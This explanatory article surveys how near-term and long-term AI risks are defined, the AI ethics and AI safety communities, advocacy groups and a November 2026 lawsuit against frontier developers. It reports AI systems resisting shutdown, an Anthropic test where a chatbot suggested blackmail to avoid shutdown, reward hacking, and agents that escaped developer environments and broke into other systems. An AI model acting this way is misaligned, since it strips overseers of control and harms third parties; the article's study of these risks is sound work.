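# Near-term and long-term AI risks: how advocacy groups divide them and how strong the evidence is

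## What "near-term" and "long-term" AI risk mean

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause harm through its own failures, the way people use it or its wider effects on society. Researchers, officials and advocacy groups (organisations that campaign to change policy, company conduct or public opinion on AI) commonly divide these harms into near-term and long-term risks. Near-term risks are harms that AI already causes or that systems like today's could cause. Long-term risks are harms that people expect mainly from much more capable AI. Neither definition sets a date, because much more capable systems may arrive soon and some harms from present systems may take decades to build up.

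Not everyone uses the terms this way. Some writers use them literally, for when a risk might arise, while others use them for how speculative a risk is or how bad it could get. Part of the disagreement over which risks deserve attention comes from that confusion.

### The main kinds of risk

An AI system is biased when it systematically treats some groups worse than others. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, gave the example of a system that refuses women the credit card limits it would grant men with identical qualifications, often because the data it learned from was already biased.

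Privacy and surveillance risks concern what the owners of AI systems can learn about people and what governments can do with the same tools. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* cites the data breaches that resulted from a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and Britain's Royal Free Hospital.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example in fraud, cyberattacks or weapons development. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI (systems that can handle many kinds of task, as chatbots do) in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report also describes unreliable systems, which fabricate information, write flawed code or give misleading advice. Such failures are more dangerous in AI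 agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, because people have less chance to step in before the damage occurs.

AI's effects on work and judgement come from its wide use across society, not from any one faulty product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early evidence of no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. On judgement, it pointed to "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. The report classes both as "systemic risks", a phrase European Union law uses differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

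Concentration of power is the risk that a few states or companies gain control over others because they control AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of African AI policy, cites research on how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems already is in a few institutions, whose influence increasingly resembles that of sovereign states.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The usually suspected cause is misalignment, where a system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A standard example is a system that resists shutdown because it could not reach its goal once switched off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, concluded that AI systems at that time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but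 were improving in relevant ones, such as autonomous operation. At its worst, loss of control is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### From two factions to "ethics" and "safety"

Worry about very capable machines is nearly as old as AI research. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traced it to I.J. Good, an early AI researcher, who wrote in 1965 that a self-improving machine could be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it stayed docile enough to control. When early predictions of human-level machines failed, the field went quiet in what became known as the "AI winter", and most researchers turned to narrow systems built for single tasks. Some avoided talking about human-level AI because they feared losing respectability.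 Later, in the space of a few years, deep learning (a method by which software learns patterns from large amounts of data) produced striking results, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) led people to take the old worry seriously. In the backlash that followed, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that such fears were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", referring mainly to discrimination.

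Baum called the two sides "futurists", who think attention should go to the potential for radically transformative AI, and "presentists", who think it should go to existing and near-term AI. Baum noted that some experts hold both views. Some futurists want to build a general intelligence. Others argue from the ethical premise that future lives count as much as present ones and may be far more numerous, and conclude that whatever could change the course of civilisation matters most. Baum found it ironic that the same principle of equality underlies the fight against racial bias. Presentists tend to be practical people who distrust claims that nobody can test. Baum thought the more important division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society, and hoped that the presentists and futurists in the second group would work together.

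A year later, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers", one focused on immediate challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, the other on less certain ones such as broad superhuman capabilities. They called the perceived disconnect a mistake. Today's policies, research directions and collaborations could shape what happens much later, so people concerned about the long term have reason to care about them. People working on present problems could in turn use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

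In the years that followed, names for the communities largely replaced names for the time horizons. By August 2022 Piper was writing about "AI ethics" teams and "AI alignment" teams. The second group is also called "AI safety", a phrase that once referred to practical matters like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. Researchers and groups in the AI ethics community work on fairness, rights, accountability and harm to people whom AI affects now. The AI safety community works on failures, dangerous capabilities and loss of control of advanced AI. Two public appeals in 2023 reinforced this division. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. A one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety placed the risk of extinction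 from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected the angry replies in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. Critics called the risks speculative, and some suspected that the appeals were meant to head off regulation or divert attention from harms already under way.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) still uses the names "AI-Ethics community" and "AI-Safety community" for convenience, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, treat the tension between the two as a persistent influence on how governments and firms choose priorities. But the new names did not make the division any clearer. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, criticize both the new pair and the old. They argue that "ethics" is misleading because concern for people in the distant future is also an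 ethical position, and that "safety" is misleading if it covers only extinction, since biased software used by police is a safety matter for the person it singles out. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice president, stretching the word to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to individuals to threats to humanity as a whole.

Another objection is historical. In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop republished, the linguist Emily Bender rejected the idea of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics as ahistorical. A schism needs a single body that later splits, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) supports Bender at least on that point, since in its account the two were never one field. It traces AI safety to philosophical writing on superintelligence, which a later research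 agenda turned into technical problems such as "reward hacking" (a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted), and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology.

### Four scales under one label

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) collected definitions of the two terms from the literature and found that writers switched criteria, sometimes within a single definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mostly when AI is much more advanced. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh used a third criterion, certainty, describing long-term concerns as less certain.

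Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four scales:

- *Capabilities*: whether the concern is with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones.
- *Impacts*: whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further in the future.
- *Certainty*: whether people understand the issue fairly well or must speculate about it.
- *Extremity*: whether the concern takes in effects of every size or gives priority to the very large ones.

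Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two are possible meanings of "near" and "long" as words about time. Certainty and extremity are not directly about time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone regard them as reasons people have for choosing one kind of problem over another.

Each scale can vary independently of the others. For example, current AI capabilities could have long-term impacts. An unjust decision system that exists today could contribute to an inequality that outlasts the system by generations, and applications that need large amounts of data could permanently change what people regard as private. However, some people who worry about humanity's future mean centuries or more by "long-term", and it is not obvious that a biased algorithm of the 2020s will still have effects that far ahead. Conversely, a very advanced system could do its damage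 within days of its first use.

An immediate risk can also be poorly understood. Attackers already use AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. Extreme risks don't require advanced technology either. The essay from the University of Cambridge points out that an accident involving ordinary machine learning could kill many people once the technology helps run critical infrastructure. Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that extremity and certainty are partly linked, because anyone looking for the largest possible effects will usually have to accept more speculation. They suspect that this tension is the real source of the division between the two camps.

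Prunkl and Whittlestone's best example of the confusion caused by mixing the scales is an exchange from 2016. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings with survey data, which suggested that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was close. Etzioni had used evidence about timing to dispute a claim about how extreme the risks could be. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the actual disagreement was about whether work on the problem today is important and tractable, and the survey had no bearing on that question.

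Further disagreements underlie the scales. Some are moral, such as whether people alive now have a special claim or whether the worst-off should come first. Others are factual, such as how fast AI will progress and whether anyone can usefully influence events far in the future. Two people can therefore choose the same research topic for different reasons. For example, one may study present-day bias because advanced AI seems remote, and another because today's injustices seem as grave as any future ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to say which scale they mean, state the assumptions behind their choice and find out the assumptions of people who choose differently. They do not ask anyone to give up a priority.

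### Four cases on the four scales

Four of the risks described above illustrate how much the single label leaves out. Their placements are judgements, and a reader could shift several of them slightly.

| Case | How advanced the AI must be | When the impact comes | How certain it is | How extreme it could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Present systems | At once, with after-effects over a working life | High | Serious for each person; large for society only through wide use |
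| AI-aided cyberattack | Present systems, though better ones could do more | At once | High that it happens; low on who gains in the end | From one emptied bank account to failed infrastructure |
| Gradual erosion of human decision-making | Present systems in wide use | Over years or decades | Middling: early evidence on individuals, little on whole societies | Possibly very large and hard to reverse |
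| Takeover by a misaligned system | Much more capable than present ones | Unknown | Low | Human extinction at worst |

Biased hiring software fits the label "near-term" by nearly every measure, which is perhaps why bias is the usual example. Cyberattacks fit it on capabilities and timing, but not if "near-term" is taken to mean "limited in scale", because the harm they cause can be as large as people usually associate with "long-term" risks.

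The two-way label does not work for the erosion of human decision-making. Sætra and Danaher describe a society that slowly loses control over its water and electricity supply as these come to rely on AI. This could happen without any single system being superhuman or having goals of its own. The risk is near-term if classified by the capability it needs, but long-term if classified by the date and possible size of its impact. Two opposing camps can easily both overlook such a case, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the binary has led researchers to neglect impacts that fall between the immediate and the very distant.

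Takeover by a misaligned system is a long-term risk on three scales, but it may not be far off in time. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) proposed abandoning the terminology because many leading experts now think the decisive breakthrough may come this decade, and calling such an event "long-term" invites confusion. Bristow and colleagues add that "near-term" is also a poor guide to timing, since bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future.

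The opening definitions avoid most of these problems by tying both terms to the capability scale alone. Hiring bias, cyberattacks and eroded judgement then all count as near-term risks because systems like today's are enough to cause them, while takeover counts as long-term whether it is five or fifty years away. The labels no longer indicate how soon a harm might occur, how likely it is or how bad it would be, so those questions need separate answers.

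### Three ways around the division

Baum later looked for a remedy in the period between the near and long term. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), Baum hypothesized that this period matters to both presentists and futurists because it is close enough to be feasible and fairly certain, and consequential enough to influence what comes later. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re, Solow-Niederman and colleagues (2019) had already described such a period, in which AI transforms people and societies while remaining mostly under human control. Baum allowed that the medium term could instead be a "dead zone", too opaque for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. Baum's evidence was mixed. Institutions that govern AI tend to last, so near-term rules could still be in force when far more capable systems appear, but it was unclear whether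 companies would have a financial incentive to develop the forerunners of such systems.

The proposal drew attention to neglected cases like the erosion of judgement, but it does less to resolve the ambiguity. Baum listed six ways to define the terms (calendar date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency), then used feasibility to define the near term and human-level general intelligence to define the long term. Baum acknowledged that using two different criteria produces odd results. Today's algorithms would remain "near-term AI" in a bomber that flies into the 2050s, while human-level AI would be "long-term AI" even if it arrived within 25 years. The medium term also shifts as time passes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion, so a good part of what looked medium-term in 2019 is already happening.

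*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) instead keeps the categories and borrows from legal theory the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a particular measure without agreeing on the principles behind it. A campaigner against discrimination and a researcher who fears loss of control could both support compulsory audits of algorithms for different reasons. Sætra and Danaher mention such audits and bans on military uses of AI as areas where this might work. Bristow and colleagues observe that the two camps back many of the same policies, which gives the idea some support. It helps less when the camps want to spend the same budget on different things, or when one side thinks that any alliance gives the other undeserved credibility.

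Sætra and Danaher address that second obstacle by distinguishing between judging a particular risk and the politics of risk. To judge a risk, they recommend the ordinary tools of risk management, such as a matrix that plots likelihood against impact so that people can compare unlike dangers. In their tentative version, runaway AI that ends in extinction has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias has an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. They point out that a chemical company prepares both for spills next month and for the collapse of its business model in twenty years, and its managers don't treat either as a distraction from the other. After assessing a risk, an organisation can tolerate it, treat it, transfer it or end the activity that causes it, so recognising a danger does not by itself make it a priority.

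The politics of risk concerns how talking about a danger affects who gains attention, whose expertise counts and which future begins to look inevitable. Critics such as Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object to talk of existential risk largely on this ground, and Sætra and Danaher doubt that these critics would ever fill in a matrix. The distinction is still useful, because a company's profit from talk of extinction is a reason to examine its motives but does not make extinction less likely, and a sincere warning can still be wrong. The matrix still has a weakness, because it requires a probability, which for an unprecedented event has to come from argument, and informed people disagree enormously about it. Many in the AI safety community would reject the "low" probability that Sætra and Danaher assign to runaway AI.

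### What the label is still good for

Despite all this, people still use the distinction, and not only from habit. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch criticises "longtermist abstractions" but says it takes current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously. Rough labels also help describe which risks get attention. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies, and sorted the risks they found into "proximate" and "structural", a pairing they compare to near-term and long-term. They needed some such division to report that the safety concerns they found were overwhelmingly proximate: disinformation, data privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs.

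Their pairing also sorts risks by who could act on them, which is a practical reason to keep two categories. A national parliament can do a good deal about disinformation or biased software within its own borders, whereas controlling frontier systems requires agreement between states. The sorting is imperfect, though. Iluobe and Selvan class concentration of power as a longer-term, structural risk, but in the same passage they cite evidence that it is already under way. They are aware of the problem and quote Prunkl and Whittlestone's caution against conflating capability, immediacy, certainty and severity.

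### Kinds of evidence

Strength of evidence and size of harm are separate questions, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* rates them separately for each class of risk. Five kinds of evidence matter most. Records of harm, such as databases of AI incidents (events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm), show that harm has occurred, but not how often it goes unreported. Controlled tests show what a system does under conditions that researchers set, which may differ from ordinary use. Close study of a single incident can show how a failure unfolded, but not how often such failures happen. Claims about events that have never occurred rest mainly on arguments and forecasts, which are only as good as their premises and the forecasters' judgement. Survey experiments, in which researchers show different messages to different groups of people and compare their answers, measure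 how talk about a risk changes opinion, not whether the risk is real.

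## What advocacy groups campaign on and how they draw the line

An advocacy group's statements are good evidence of what it claims and wants, but poor evidence of how large a risk is. In 2026, the groups no longer divide neatly into two camps. Some put extinction first and some put present harm first, but a growing number raise both in the same petition or lawsuit. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes "a range of competing voices and ideologies", whereas earlier accounts described two sides.

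### The size of the field

The number of groups has clearly grown, but the available figures count different things. By December 2026, 313 organisations and 908 individuals had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles that the Future of Life Institute helped to coordinate. The signatories include unions, faith groups and family-policy groups that work mostly on other subjects, so the figure of 313 measures how many organisations will take a public position on AI, not how many AI advocacy groups exist. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body that began in September 2026, has more than 50 members. Its membership is a stricter measure because members are meant to work together, but it still includes general foreign-policy institutes such as the Atlantic Council.

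Even well-known groups seem to have few staff. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, calls itself the oldest and largest AI think tank in the world. It has a little over 35 full-time staff, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement of the Declaration.

Over about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026). Ten American foundations have since pledged $500 million over five years to a programme called Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* presents the programme as a way to give people a stake in the technology's future. Pollard put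 the purpose more bluntly in the headline *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*. The two sums are hard to compare because much of the older money trained specialists who went on to work in AI companies, universities and government, while Humanity AI also covers education and the arts.

### Ten groups compared

The table summarises what ten prominent groups emphasise in their campaigns. Most work on more than one risk, and several now cover more risks than when they began.

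| Group | Risks it puts first | Evidence it relies on | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Extinction; misuse for weapons | Expert signatures; technical research | Treat extinction risk as a global priority |
| Future of Life Institute | Loss of control; more recently also harm to children and jobs | Expert signatures; opinion polls; scorecards of AI companies | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees |
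| ControlAI | Extinction | Warnings from scientists and company heads | A ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI | Extinction and loss of control | Expert warnings and surveys | An international halt to training the most powerful systems |
| AI Now Institute | Concentration of corporate power | Studies of the industry and its politics | Strong limits on large AI companies |
| Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | Harm to workers and marginalised groups | Research with the people affected | Transparency and accountability from companies |
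| Algorithmic Justice League | Bias, notably in facial recognition | Tests of commercial systems; personal accounts | Equitable and accountable AI |
| Center for Humane Technology | Manipulation and emotional dependence, especially among children | Individual cases and lawsuits | Legal liability for AI products |
| Encode | Harm to young people; catastrophic misuse | Reported harms; expert warnings | Laws on child safety and on the most advanced systems |
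| Public Citizen | Harm to consumers; since November 2026 also catastrophe | AI incidents; executives' own warnings | A court order against new frontier models |

The evidence a group cites depends heavily on the risk it campaigns on. The Algorithmic Justice League can test a face-recognition product on different groups of people and publish the error rates. ControlAI relies on the authority of people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, because extinction cannot be tested. This difference comes from the risks themselves and does not show that one group is more careful than the other.

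These campaigns make little use of the terms "near-term" and "long-term." Neither appears in the Declaration, which warns of a "race to replace" people, or in the opening of the complaint in Public Citizen's lawsuit, which alleges that the most advanced systems are "already" breaking the law. Words like "race" and "already" convey urgency without committing anyone to a forecast.

### Where the groups draw the line

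The Center for AI Safety puts extinction first. Its one-sentence statement of May 2023 reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind deep learning, signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was easy to sign because it gives no cause, date, probability or remedy. The signatures are therefore evidence that many experts took the possibility seriously, but not that they agreed on how likely it was or what to do about it.

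Others who put extinction first are far more definite. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told NPR (2025) that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. ControlAI and PauseAI want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. People who hold this view need not think present harms are trivial, but they often treat them as somebody else's responsibility. On the website of the newsletter Transformer, a reader objected to an article arguing that unemployed people should have more of a voice in AI safety campaigns. The reader wrote that the damaged job market is "not a safety problem; it's a governance problem".

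DAIR starts from present harms instead. Timnit Gebru founded it after Google dismissed her from its AI ethics team. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present" and result from what people and companies do with automated systems. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a journalist's post about campaigners who fear extinction, describes the wider AI ethics camp as favouring regulation while often dismissing human-level AI as "a sci-fi story or a scam". These positions reflect two separate beliefs: that people overstate the speed of AI progress, and that those already suffering harm should get attention first. The first could turn out to be wrong, but rapid progress would not refute the second.

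Some in this camp add that talk of extinction serves the companies. It could advertise their products as immensely powerful, or encourage expensive rules that only large firms can afford to follow. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, makes the point about expensive rules, with OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as its examples. The industry's behaviour since then only partly fits the charge. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that super PACs (American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by Meta and OpenAI have attacked "doomers" for impeding American progress. They would hardly do that if such talk helped the whole industry. They complain that the resulting regulation would favour Anthropic, so the charge may still hold in a narrower form, in which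 one company gains at its rivals' expense.

The essay on Schneier's website draws the line differently, between companies and everyone else. It sorts the debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors" (people who argue from national security), mostly agrees with the reformers, and argues that the real contest is about control. It proposes to "double down on the rules that we know limit corporate power" and to create a publicly run AI project that would compete with private ones. The AI Now Institute, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League made a similar argument in a joint statement against an AI plan written "by and for tech billionaires". Groups that work on civil rights, consumer protection, disability and the environment joined them.

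The reasoning behind this position is that the same few companies decide what to build and release, and impose the risks on people who never agreed to them, whether today's systems are unreliable gadgets or forerunners of superintelligence. Outside control over those companies would therefore reduce both near-term and long-term harm. This argument works well for surveillance, exploitative labour or a reckless release, but less well for misalignment, because a misaligned system would act against its owners too. The Transformer reader who called the job market a governance problem also made that objection. It applies equally to a public AI project, which would have to solve the same technical problem as a private one.

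Finally, some campaigners drop the distinction. Ekō, which runs online petitions against corporate abuses, asked its supporters to sign the Declaration in an appeal that covers spying, addicted children, propaganda, energy bills and healthcare costs. Ekō writes in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) that AI "should enrich humanity, not wipe us out". The appeal lists extinction among the things that billionaires are doing to the public. Ekō does not try to show there that these harms are equally likely or have the same remedy.

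The Future of Life Institute has also moved toward near-term harms. Its stated purpose since 2014 has been to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", but Hardin records that in March 2026 its president, Anthony Aguirre, first raised AI systems that "have harmed children and ruined lives", then jobs and concentrated power. That same month the governor of Florida told state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from harmful AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance.

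### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Declaration is the most ambitious attempt so far to put the two sets of concerns in one text. Its supporters drafted it in workshops, settled the wording in New Orleans in late January 2026 and published it on 4 March. The organisations backing it include the technology arm of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the parents' group ParentsRISE! and Public Citizen.

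The individual signatories are just as mixed. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both warn of extinction, signed, as did Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later joined Microsoft.

The text has 33 principles under five headings:

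- *Keeping humans in charge* includes an off-switch for powerful systems and a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, along with strong public support.
- *Avoiding concentration of power* opposes AI monopolies and government bailouts, and asks for democratic decisions about AI's role in work and society.
- *Protecting the human experience* calls for safety tests of chatbots before release, including tests for whether they increase suicidal thoughts, and for clear labels on AI-generated content.
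- *Human agency and liberty* covers personal data, free speech and the refusal of legal personhood to AI systems.
- *Responsibility and accountability for AI companies* would make developers liable for defects and would send some executives to criminal court, for example those responsible for catastrophic harm.

Only a few of these principles are mainly about long-term risks under the capability test. The clearest cases are the superintelligence ban and the rule against systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown. Most of the others would make sense even if AI never became more capable than it is now. The word "extinction" does not appear, which is striking in a project that the Future of Life Institute coordinated.

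The Declaration's 33 principles cover children, privacy, addiction and monopoly, but none of them mentions bias or discrimination, the central concern of the AI ethics community for most of its history. A requirement that AI be "transparent, accountable, reliable" comes closest. The Declaration does join near-term and long-term risks, but the near-term risks it includes are ones that conservatives, unions and religious groups could agree on.

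The signatories also committed to less than the long list suggests. In the Future of Life Institute's version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), they "agree with the spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute used the same phrase, then published its own statement asking for stronger labour rights, a say for workers in AI research and protection of their civil rights. It also warned of "discriminatory" outcomes, which the main text had left out. The statement rejected the idea that the spread of AI is inevitable and stressed the technology's limitations. This position fits awkwardly with a ban on superintelligence, which presupposes that someone might soon build it.

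The alliance still resembles the "incompletely theorized agreement" that Stix and Maas recommended, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Senator Bernie Sanders on the same side. But such agreement is easiest to keep while nobody has to choose between measures. A legislature with time for one bill would have to decide between chatbot tests and a superintelligence ban, and the Declaration does not rank them.

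Its organisers also cite public support. In a web survey of 1,004 likely voters, 80% preferred human control with strong oversight, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Protecting children from manipulative AI had 73% support, and prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe had 69%. However, the campaign chose the questions, and respondents could agree with a cautious-sounding principle without giving anything up. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and effects on human relationships. The two results are compatible because many people would accept a ban on superintelligence if asked, even though they worry more about other effects of AI.

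### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

In September 2026 some of the same people set up a permanent organisation. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced members from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and "movement-building". The businessman Frank McCourt, who created Project Liberty, co-founded the Coalition with Aguirre and three others. The Coalition's steering committee consists of Project Liberty, the Future of Life Institute, the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network, the advisory group Ergo Impact and Mila, the Quebec AI research institute that Bengio founded.

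The Pro-Human AI Coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its five lines of work are coordinating policy, bringing together countries other than the United States and China, testing campaign messages, influencing markets and designing a "pro-human AI stack" (the layers of technology used to build AI products). Unlike groups such as PauseAI, the coalition plans to build an alternative, and it wants to create demand for better AI products rather than stop AI.

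Its members come from both of the older communities. They include AI Safety Asia, the AI Whistleblowers Initiative and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness, inclusion and accountability. Only months before, the center's president, Merve Hickok, had complained about the effect of money on the opposing AI camps. The center's membership suggests that her criticism did not rule out working together.

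### The November lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit organisations asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups. They are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

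The legal route is a state law against unfair competition, which the plaintiffs use to challenge business practices they consider unlawful. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five such practices:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated rounds;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
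- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance because it endangers public health and interferes with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. They say the threat from AI has injured them by forcing them to divert resources from other work.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts with events that have happened and moves to events that nobody has seen. It opens with AI agents that got out of OpenAI's protected environments in July and broke into another company's platform. It then lists an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and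 a bypassed paywall around vote-count data in Georgia. The plaintiffs then turn to bioweapons and a permanent loss of control. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) puts bioweapons and cyberattacks first, so the publicity stresses misuse more than the complaint's opening does.

If the complaint describes the incidents correctly, they are evidence that developers do not fully control their agents in ordinary conditions, but not that the same failures would grow into a catastrophe. To argue that they could, the plaintiffs rely largely on statements by the companies' own leaders. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", though great companies will come of it first. They also cite the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really,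 really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These quotations can help a lawsuit by showing that executives knew of a possible danger, but they are weak evidence of how large the danger is. Altman's remark is more than a decade old and sounds at least half like a joke. Amodei's figure is a personal estimate, includes outcomes short of extinction, and leaves a 75% chance that things go well, as Swenson notes. Critics in the AI ethics community often treat such warnings as advertising, but the plaintiffs take them at face value and write that the companies "are not wrong".

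Bot Mutiny reported that, by 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and the defendants had not filed a response. A narrower request from the state of Florida, still pending then, asks a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. By contrast, a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development.

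### How campaigns reach the public

For years the groups that feared extinction spoke mainly to officials, academics and AI companies. Several now also pay to reach the general public. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and early 2026 had drawn a total of just over 8,000 views when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the group. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator in 2025 drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said the strategy was a response to a "massive awareness gap".

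The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 such projects through a fund that planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society. They did not have to cover extinction. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, mostly covers AI in relation to work and jobs.

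View counts show how many times a video was watched, not whether viewers believed it. Hank Green, the presenter behind SciShow, took ControlAI's sponsorship and still said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Competition for views also affects what people are told. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but people who saw only the title could not tell that it came from a staged test. Researchers have used survey experiments to study whether messages of this kind change people's priorities.

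### The 2026 midterm elections

American charities can campaign on issues but cannot support or oppose candidates. Much of the groups' election-year work was therefore advertising about AI in general, while separate political committees spent money on candidates. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute began a campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. It advertised in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which were all due to elect a US senator that November. The institute said it wanted to take the debate out of Washington and Silicon Valley.

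The super PACs on the other side wanted few restrictions on the industry. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also launched one, and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI. Groups that favour regulation had their own committees, which worried some sympathisers. One Transformer reader warned that spending such money on contested primaries could "turn off potential allies", because voters dislike political spending from hidden donors.

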